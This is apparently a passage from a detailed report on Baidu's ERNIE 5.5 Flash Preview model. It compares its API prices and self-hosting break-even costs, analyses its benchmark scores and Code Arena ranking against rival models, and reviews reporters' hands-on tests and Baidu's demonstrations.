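The last column assumes that each seller accepts such a long input. Baidu's listed price for the October version of DeepSeek's model works out to about 2 and 8 yuan, so Baidu seems to charge its own busy-time price for that model too. Doubleword had no ERNIE 5.5 model in mid-November, when the Preview weights weren't yet public, but it offers to add models within 24 hours on request.

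The time of day affects the price more than the choice between Preview and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's peak hours are 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC on weekdays, according to LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. These are office hours in Beijing and make up 21% of the week. If Baidu's peak hours are similar, a company in New York would pay the lower price for its entire working day.

Some sellers also charge more for long prompts. Amplifying lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, but five times as much for prompts above 100,000 tokens. The published prices for Preview include no such surcharge. Haiku is cheaper than Preview for a 90,000-token prompt, but a 150,000-token prompt costs 2.1 cents with Preview outside busy times and 7.5 cents with Haiku, if Haiku's higher rate applies to the whole prompt.

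These comparisons can go out of date within weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model closest to Preview in size, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens in the summer, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek raised its prices in August and cut them in September. The September cut lowered the off-peak price of cached input from $0.007 to $0.003 per million tokens, according to DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*.

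### Cost per finished task

A model with a low price per token can be expensive if it writes too much or fails too often. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, "defaults to wildly overthinking things". Providers normally charge for reasoning as output, so if one model uses 100,000 reasoning tokens on a job and another uses 25,000, the first model's reasoning costs four times as much at the same price per token.

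If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average token cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by p. On DeepSWE, a software-repair benchmark, Local Model Watch lists 71.2% for Preview, 77.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and 63.4% for GLM-5.3-Flash. At 5.15 yuan per attempt, a finished repair would cost 7.23 yuan with Preview, 6.69 with DeepSeek and 8.12 with GLM. Preview scores higher than DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, so at the same cost per attempt it would be the cheaper of the two there. The published scores don't include token counts. If Preview used 20% fewer tokens per attempt than DeepSeek on DeepSWE, its finished repairs would be cheaper despite its lower score.

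Checking failed attempts can cost more than the tokens. For each finished repair, Preview would fail 0.40 times on average and DeepSeek 0.30 times. If a programmer who costs 200 yuan an hour takes 15 minutes to notice each failure, Preview's extra failures add about 5 yuan per repair, ten times the difference in token cost. A company should therefore compare models on 50 or 100 of its own tasks and record the tokens used, the failures and the time spent checking.

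### The break-even point

Let H be the hourly cost of a machine, and suppose it processes I million input tokens and O million output tokens in an hour. The same tokens would cost I·p_in + O·p_out through the API, where p_in and p_out are the prices per million. The ratio is

R = H / (I·p_in + O·p_out).

Self-hosting is cheaper when R is below 1.

Eight 141 GB GPUs can hold the FP8 version with room for many requests. Suppose such a server rents for $24 (168 yuan) an hour, or $3 per GPU. Quotes vary considerably by provider and contract, but R changes in proportion to the quote, so a quote of $16 would reduce every ratio below by a third.

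At high use, we assume the server processes 20,000 new input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per second. That would take about 8% of the GPUs' theoretical peak compute, not counting attention, so a well-tuned server might be several times faster. Very long inputs would slow it down. At low use, we assume the server gets 5% of the high-use load.

| Use | Input per hour, millions | Output per hour, millions | API cost off-peak / busy, yuan | R off-peak / busy |
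|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72 | 7.2 | 101 / 202 | 1.7 / 0.8 |
| Low | 3.6 | 0.36 | 5 / 10 | 33 / 17 |

At low use, the API is far cheaper at any time. At high use, the server is cheaper only when Baidu charges its busy-time price. If the server ran at full load all week and Baidu's busy times matched DeepSeek's, R would be about 1.4. To break even at the off-peak price, the server would need to process 120 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens an hour, or 150 requests the size of the example repository, each with 80,000 tokens of reasoning. With the launch discount, it would need to process twice as many tokens.

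Caching can change which option is cheaper. With prefix caching, a company's own server processes only the new tokens at each step, whereas an API without a cache discount charges for all 42 million tokens of the 50-step job. Self-hosting would then break even at four such jobs an hour, even at off-peak prices. If the API charged 10% of the normal price for cached input, breaking even would take 33 jobs an hour. At 2%, it would take 92, which is more than the assumed server can process unless several jobs share the same cached repository.

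For example, 20 programmers who each run five of these jobs a day would run 2,200 in a month of 22 working days. At off-peak prices, the API would cost 93,600 yuan without a cache discount, 11,300 if cached input is billed at 10% of the normal input price, and 4,000 if it is billed at 2%. Renting the server for eight hours each working day would cost 29,600 yuan, and the jobs would use about a sixth of its assumed input capacity. Whether renting is cheaper therefore depends more on Baidu's rate for cached input than on the exact rental price.

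### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula covers one server and makes no allowance for failures or staff time. A second server for redundancy would raise the rent in the example to 59,100 yuan a month. A quarter of an engineer's time, at 40,000 yuan a month for a full-time position, would add 10,000. The total of 69,100 is still below the API bill without a cache discount, but far above the other two API bills. A company could avoid renting a second server by sending requests to Baidu's API whenever its own server is down, if its data rules allow it.

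Someone also has to update the inference engine, repeat the company's tests after each update and watch for requests that fill the memory. A server rented by the hour has to load 289 GB of weights every morning, which takes about four minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. The company also pays to store the weights overnight.

Buying a server lowers the hourly cost but commits the company for years. If a machine costs $300,000 and lasts four years, the purchase comes to $8.56 an hour, and electricity might add a dollar. At off-peak prices, R at high use would fall from 1.7 to about 0.7. This assumes four years of high use and stable API prices, but DeepSeek changed its prices twice in two months. If API prices halve after a year, R rises to 1.3 for the remaining three years.

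### Reasons that do not depend on price

A contract or law may require a company to keep its code or its customers' records away from outside services. Renting a GPU server protects that data less than owning one, since the data is still on another company's machine, but the customer chooses the provider and the country and controls what the software logs.

With access to the weights, a company can also fine-tune the model. 爱范儿 mentions adapting it to a particular field, fitting it to a company's tools and optimizing how it runs. Training on the company's old bug reports might raise the model's success rate on the company's code, which would lower the cost per finished task. Baidu warns that further training and agents both add to compute and memory costs, and the API price doesn't cover a company's own fine-tuning.

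A downloaded model stays the same until the company running it replaces it. Providers can change hosted models at short notice. TechNode reported that from 14 September, four days after the announcement, DeepSeek would send requests for V4 Pro to the new V4.1 Flash. According to Yotta Labs, DeepSeek later withdrew that plan, but customers who had tested an application with V4 Pro had only days to test it with a different model. The name "Preview" suggests that Baidu will replace this model too. A bank that must show a regulator how its system reached a decision last year has good reason to keep its own copy of the weights and the version of the engine that ran them.

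## Benchmark scores and first hands-on tests

Baidu's own benchmark scores are the largest body of evidence on what Preview can do. The main outside result comes from Code Arena, a website where visitors vote on programs that AI models write. Two Chinese technology sites also tried Preview on games, videos and office work when it came out.

### Scores on twelve tests

The table shows twelve of the rows that Local Model Watch reproduces from Baidu's model card, with scores out of 100. They do not include AA-LCR, the long-document test. The DeepSeek column is for the 17 October version.

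| Test | What it asks | Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete jobs on a command line | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9* | 44.4 / 42.4* | 41.8 / 38.8* | 35.8 / 37.9* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Repair or extend real software | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Build a whole codebase from a written description | 64.8 | 68.1 / 62.7* | 65.8* | 58.0 / 58.8* | 56.3 / 57.5* |
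| CookieBench | Write code as an agent | 88.2 | 87.9* | 88.8* | 80.4* | 76.9* |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office processes across several applications | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2* | 56.2 / 55.2* | 48.2 / 50.7* | 48.8 / 48.7* |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Do long assignments from banking, consulting and law | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9* | 77.6 / 75.0* | 56.6 / 59.2* | 52.8 / 52.9* |
| SpreadsheetBench V2 | Edit and build spreadsheets | 36.4 | 34.7* | 34.5* | 32.7* | 31.5* |
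| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Answer questions from a large collection of documents | 67.9 | 63.4* | 63.8* | 59.3* | 64.4* |
| SkillsBench 1.1 | Use packaged instructions to do specialist tasks | 73.5 | 67.5* | 77.4* | 62.0* | 65.4* |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Combine many software tools in one long job | 75.0 | 71.2* | 73.1* | 73.0 / 72.2* | 78.5 / 76.8* |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 87.4 | 80.3* | 91.8* | 77.8* | 74.6* |
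| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer expert-level questions without tools | 46.4† | 44.0† | 46.7*† | 42.0† | 39.9 |

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview leads on four of the twelve tests: Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA. It beats GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, on all twelve. Hy4, its strongest rival in these tests, beats it on seven.

Of these tests, DeepSWE is the closest to the login example because it involves changing existing software. Preview scores 5.8 points below DeepSeek on it and 3.7 below Hy4. Preview's lead on Terminal-Bench is also relevant, since programmers spend much of their debugging time running commands and reading the output.

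The leads are small, between 1.4 and 3.5 points. If two models score around 45% and every result is independent, each would need to attempt about 4,500 tasks for a 2.1-point gap to be twice its standard error. Agent benchmarks rarely have more than a few hundred. Giving all the models the same tasks and averaging several runs reduces the number needed, but the table is still much better evidence that Preview performs about as well as the other models than that it ranks first or second on a particular test.

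The table also leaves out some rivals, because Local Model Watch shortened the card's list and gave preference to models with open weights. 雷峰网 describes an earlier chart, from the launch, in which Preview came first on only two of eight benchmarks, AutomationBench and SpreadsheetBench. It came second on OfficeQA, where it leads in the table above, and on DeepSWE, where two models in the table beat it. The two comparisons must therefore have used different rivals, unless Baidu revised its scores in between. Baidu said only that Preview had achieved "competitive" scores, which 雷峰网 calls restrained wording.

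### When one model has two scores

The AA-LCR scores suggested that a star marks Baidu's own test of a rival, and a DeepSWE score for GLM-5.3-Flash supports this. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results*, a proposal to add the scores from Zhipu's model card to the model's page, lists 63.4 on DeepSWE. Baidu's table has the same score without a star, so unstarred scores for rivals are probably the ones their makers published. Local Model Watch describes every score as the publisher's measurement, which would not explain the pairs.

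The dagger on HLE probably marks scores on the text-only questions. Some HLE questions include an image, which Preview can't view. If so, the 39.9 for GLM-5.3-Flash covers the whole exam and isn't strictly comparable with the other four scores in the row.

A score also means little without the version and conditions of the test. Zhipu reports 84.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Hugging Face, but the same model gets 35.8 on version 4.0 in Baidu's table. Preview's 46.5 on version 4.0 is the better score, though it would look poor beside the 84.3. Zhipu also reports 55.3 on HLE, over 15 points above the figure in Baidu's table, most likely because Zhipu let the model use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

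Seventeen cells in the table contain both a published score and one from Baidu. The median difference between the two is 2.0 points, about the size of Preview's leads. Baidu's scores were lower than the published ones in all four DeepSeek cells and all three Hy4 cells, but for the two GLM models they were on average 0.4 points higher than Zhipu's. Baidu's setup therefore doesn't seem to have lowered every rival's scores.

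By far the largest difference is on APEX-Agents, where DeepSeek's model has a published score of 69.8 but scored 43.9 in Baidu's run. That is 37% lower with no change to the model, if both tests used the same version. An agent on this benchmark has to work through files with software tools and hand in a finished piece of work, so a fault at any step can spoil the whole task.

If the software stops agents after 100 steps, an agent that can solve 70 of 100 tasks but needs 120 steps for 26 of those 70 will score 44. The wrong tool-call parser can have a similar effect. Other possible causes are a smaller allowance for reasoning, a shorter context window or a stricter grader. Zhipu's models got nearly the same scores in both setups, so Baidu's setup probably worked in general but had a problem specific to DeepSeek's model.

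Preview's 64.2 is between DeepSeek's two scores. Preview ranks third of the five models on APEX-Agents using the published scores, and second using Baidu's, which put DeepSeek last. It also moves from third to second on NL2Repo-Bench. Its rank on the other ten tests is the same with either set of scores.

Baidu's runs are more likely to treat the models alike, since one team tested them all, but that team also built Preview and knew which settings suited it. The published scores show what each rival can do when its maker chooses the settings. With published scores used wherever they exist, Hy4 averages 66.3 over the twelve tests, Preview 65.3 and DeepSeek 63.9. With Baidu's scores instead, Hy4 drops to 65.8 and DeepSeek to 60.9. APEX-Agents alone accounts for more than two of the three points DeepSeek loses.

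A company choosing between these two models should therefore test them in the agent software it plans to use. If DeepSeek's model works properly there, the published 69.8 is the better guide to its ability.

### The comparison of base models

Baidu also compared Base with three other base models. 智东西 gives their sizes, in billions of parameters:

| Model | Maker | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
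| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 280 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 284 | 13 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 295 | 21 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 310 | 15 |

Baidu reported that Base led in several areas. 智东西 highlights reasoning, code and academic subjects as well as long texts, and calls this the best result for a model of its size. Base has the fewest parameters of the four models, and Tencent's model uses 50% more per token than Base, so the result is good if it holds up.

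However, the rival models were not their makers' newest. DeepSeek had already released V4.1 Flash, and Baidu later compared Preview with Tencent's Hy4 instead of Hy3. Base-model tests also measure something different from the tests in the table above. A researcher usually shows the model a few solved examples and has it answer the next one, which tests knowledge and reasoning but not whether the model can complete a long task with tools. The results matter most to companies that want to train Base themselves.

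### How Code Arena turns votes into a ranking

Code Arena's WebDev board ranks models by how much people like the websites they build. Its predecessor, WebDev Arena, opened in December 2024. A visitor there describes a web application, such as a simple chess game, and two models each build one. The visitor tries both and votes for the better one, as LMArena's *WebDev Arena* explains. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the visitor doesn't know which models built them, and the site shows applications even if they contain errors, so a model that produces a broken page will usually lose the vote.

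The site then calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairs. If two models have scores R_A and R_B, the usual form of the method gives the chance that a voter prefers A as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head vote, and a model with a 75-point lead has about a 61% chance. The software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A usually beats C, and C usually beats B, A will get a higher score than B.

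The precision of a model's score depends on its number of votes. For a model that meets opponents of equal strength, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores. Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, had 391,241 votes on 90 models on 19 June. Each vote involves two models, so the average model had about 8,700 votes, which gives a standard error of under four points. After only 1,000 votes, the standard error would be 11 points, and the 95% range would extend about 22 points either way.

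Preview had 1,668 points on 12 November, the day after its launch, according to 钛媒体. That put it second among open models and fourth among Chinese ones, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and one other. New models need a minimum number of votes to enter the ranking, so people had probably been voting on Preview's pages before Baidu announced it.

Preview's position may have changed since 12 November, because Arena updates the scores as votes come in. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the rankings for 16 to 22 November, shows that Tencent's Hy4 had joined the WebDev board. If Hy4 ranked above Preview, Preview would have dropped to fifth among Chinese models. 紫牛新闻 repeated the 12 November score and places on 24 November, but in nearly the same words as the launch coverage, so it may have reused those figures without checking the board again.

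These votes measure whether people like a web page after a few minutes of use. IT之家 cautions that the rankings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute measure of ability. A login page can look good and respond quickly while storing passwords without encryption, and most voters would never notice. The votes also favour models that are good at visual design, a skill that helps a company build websites but hardly matters for finding faults in existing code.

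The WebDev board includes both simple pages and tasks where the model has to plan several steps and use tools. Arena also ranks models separately for each category of request, using the same method but only that category's votes. A company that wants Preview for one type of website can learn more from the matching category than from the overall score, although fewer votes make the category score less precise.

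### Other outside tests and the strongest closed models

Independent results for Preview were still sparse in early December 2026. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-LCR, is a good place to look for more because it runs its own tests and publishes its method. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the company's own version of AutomationBench among the nine tests in its main index. Preview leads Baidu's table on both, so results there would test two of its four leads. The page classes the original HLE and AA-LCR, the two tests used in the card's reasoning rows, as "legacy" evaluations.

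SvelteBench is an independent test of whether models can write components for Svelte, a tool for building websites. On 3 December it had results for 286 models, and 39 of them, including DeepSeek's October model, had a perfect score. GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.9%. Nearly all the scores near the top are multiples of one ninetieth, so that 1.1-point gap is probably a single failed attempt. Preview is not among the 85 highest entries, so either nobody has run the test on it or it scored no more than 94.4%. A smaller Baidu model, ERNIE Light DT, scored 97.8%.

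Preview's test results give only a rough idea of how far it is from closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. None of the four rivals in the table above is a leading closed model. On the WebDev board, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,654 points on 19 June, the highest among the models Arena featured. Preview scored slightly higher five months later, with 1,668. Scores from different dates are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the other models on the board, but Preview seems to build web pages about as well as one of the best closed models did in the summer. Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at $40 per million tokens, while Preview's output costs a little over $1 at Baidu's full busy-time price.

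Closed models have improved since June, and a separate Arena ranking shows where the leading Chinese models stood in late November. It covers general text requests, and IT之家 reports these scores and places:

| Model | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1,527 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 1,520 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 1,513 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 | 1,503 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1,488 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 26 | 1,484 |
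| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 | 1,482 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max both beat Preview on the WebDev board but missed the top 20 here. Preview is therefore probably behind the best closed models in general ability, since Baidu's emphasis on code makes it unlikely that Preview is relatively better at general text than at web pages.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is 45 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, which means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. Both models can answer many chatbot requests well, so this percentage may hide a much larger difference on hard tasks such as a long software repair. A company that can use either kind of model should test both on its hardest tasks to see whether the closed model's extra successes justify its price.

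### What reporters got from Preview

钛媒体 and 雷峰网 published their own tests on 12 November. For comparison, the last row has Baidu's demonstration of a game made with Unreal Engine, a widely used game-development program.

| Task | Who ran it | Time | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with a personality quiz | 钛媒体 | 136.88 seconds | Complete and attractive |
| 3D version of the board game gomoku | 钛媒体 | Under 2 minutes | Playable, but much like other models' versions |
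| Business board game | 钛媒体 | Nearly 20 minutes | Largely complete and easy to learn |
| Two 15-second art history videos | 钛媒体 | About 40 minutes each | Coherent, the Chinese one better than the Western one |
| 32-page report on the memory-chip industry | 钛媒体 | Under 5 minutes | A finished report, with a mark of 93.8 |
| Cartoon rhythm game | 雷峰网 | About 7 minutes 32 seconds | Playable after several rounds |
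| Martial arts game in Unreal Engine | Baidu | 11 hours | A working third-person game |

The quiz had six questions about friendship, such as whether the user would be the first to contact an old friend. The page had to convert the answers into scores on three traits and display a result the user could copy. 钛媒体 praised the muted colours and the layout, which Preview chose itself, and noted that the model had filled in steps of the quiz that the request left out. The result is useful for someone who wants a small page quickly, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle larger projects, where it has to understand code that someone else wrote.

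The gomoku game is the least informative of these tests because, as 钛媒体 points out, models produce very similar results when asked for a small game in one sentence. The site says Preview was faster than other leading Chinese models but doesn't give their times. The board game was harder because it combined chance with business strategy and needed characters, industries and shops that worked together. Preview invented most of these from a short request.

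For the videos, Preview wrote code that drew the pictures without an outside image library. The first video ran from cave paintings through classical sculpture and the Renaissance to modern art. The second went from patterns on ancient Chinese bronzes to ink painting and modern styles. 钛媒体 also made short clips in other genres and found the scripts strong and the characters mostly consistent, but saw room for improvement in complicated movements and long shots. Forty minutes for 15 seconds of film is slow if the user has to watch and correct each version, though the model can work unattended.

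The industry report needs the most caution. At Baidu's claimed 200 tokens per second, Preview could write at most 60,000 tokens in five minutes, including its reasoning and any searches. That is fewer than 1,900 tokens for each of the 32 pages, which is enough to write them but leaves little room to check them. A fluent, well-organized report can still contain a wrong price or an invented forecast, so an investor would have to check its figures against the original sources. The score of 93.8 would be more informative if the grader had also scored other models' reports on the same topic, without knowing which model wrote each one.

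雷峰网 gave Preview a much longer request, for an original rhythm game in which the player punches in time with the music while surrounding cartoon characters react to each hit or miss. The difficult part is tracking the characters' states. If a character becomes nervous after several misses and the code never resets it, later scenes also go wrong. Preview produced a version with the characters' entrances, the timing of the hits and a closing scene, but it took several rounds. A user who expects a working game from the first answer may be disappointed.

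### Baidu's own demonstrations

Baidu's main example of game development is 《云岫行》, a martial arts game set among misty stone peaks and a clifftop temple. 雷峰网 reports that Preview built it in Unreal Engine 5.8 over 11 hours. The model combined scenery and other assets made for several generations of the engine and wrote the game in C++. Playtesting revealed a misplaced camera and characters that floated above the ground or ran in the wrong direction. Preview wrote tests for these faults, then fixed the game until it passed.

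钛媒体 saw no obvious clipping or camera errors in Baidu's demonstration video, but Baidu chose what to show and could have edited out faults that a player would find within minutes. Much of what makes the game look good came from existing material, so the demonstration is better evidence of programming and integration than of 3D art. Neither site explains who did the playtesting. If Baidu's staff found the floating characters and described them to the model, its 11 hours of work included some human help with visual problems that a text-only model can't see.

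A larger but less spectacular demonstration may be more informative. Baidu says Preview built nearly 100 small phone games from complete design documents, in eight genres that include racing, card games and tower defence. 雷峰网 describes 24 of these as featured works. Many keep the rules separate from the graphics, so software can play a game thousands of times without drawing it. Baidu used automatic players and searches through possible moves to check whether levels could be completed and whether the difficulty was balanced. The published account doesn't include the number of games that passed these checks at the first attempt, which would be a measure of reliability.

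In one demonstration, Preview wrote more than 10,000 lines of code to animate a pelican cycling through 20 styles of art. The video lasts nearly two minutes, and the bird stays recognizable throughout. Preview had more help here than in 钛媒体's tests, because an image generator made the backgrounds for three scenes and the concept came from a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili. In another demonstration, two copies of Preview divided the work on an airport scene. One built the terminal and airfield in Blender from map data, and the other built the aircraft. They then had to match scale, position and camera angle. None of the reporters' tasks tested this kind of coordination.

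### How much one successful trial can prove

A successful demonstration shows that Preview can do a task, but gives very little evidence of how often it will succeed. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten successes in ten attempts, the lower limit is 74%. 雷峰网 likewise warns that its rhythm game, as a single case, can't fully show how stable the model's output is.

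Selective publication weakens the evidence further, because journalists have little reason to write about dull failures and companies have good reason to omit them. The people who judged the results also knew they came from Preview. The reports are still useful because they show which kinds of work are worth trying and roughly how long a user will wait. 钛媒体's remarks about movement and long shots also point to weaknesses that Baidu's scores don't cover.

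A company can get much better evidence by testing the models on its own work, at modest cost. For the login example, it could choose 20 old faults it has already fixed, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have Preview and one rival attempt each fault five times. Automatic tests, including some the models can't see, should decide whether each fix works. A programmer who doesn't know which model wrote which fix can then judge whether the code is acceptable.

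This gives 100 attempts per model, but the five attempts at each fault are likely to have similar results, so the 100 attempts provide less information than one attempt at each of 100 different faults would. The repeated attempts do show how consistent a model is. A model that always repairs ten faults and never repairs the other ten has the same 50% success rate as one that repairs each fault about half the time. The company can learn which faults to give the first model. It can rerun the second when an attempt fails, provided it has a test that recognizes a good repair.
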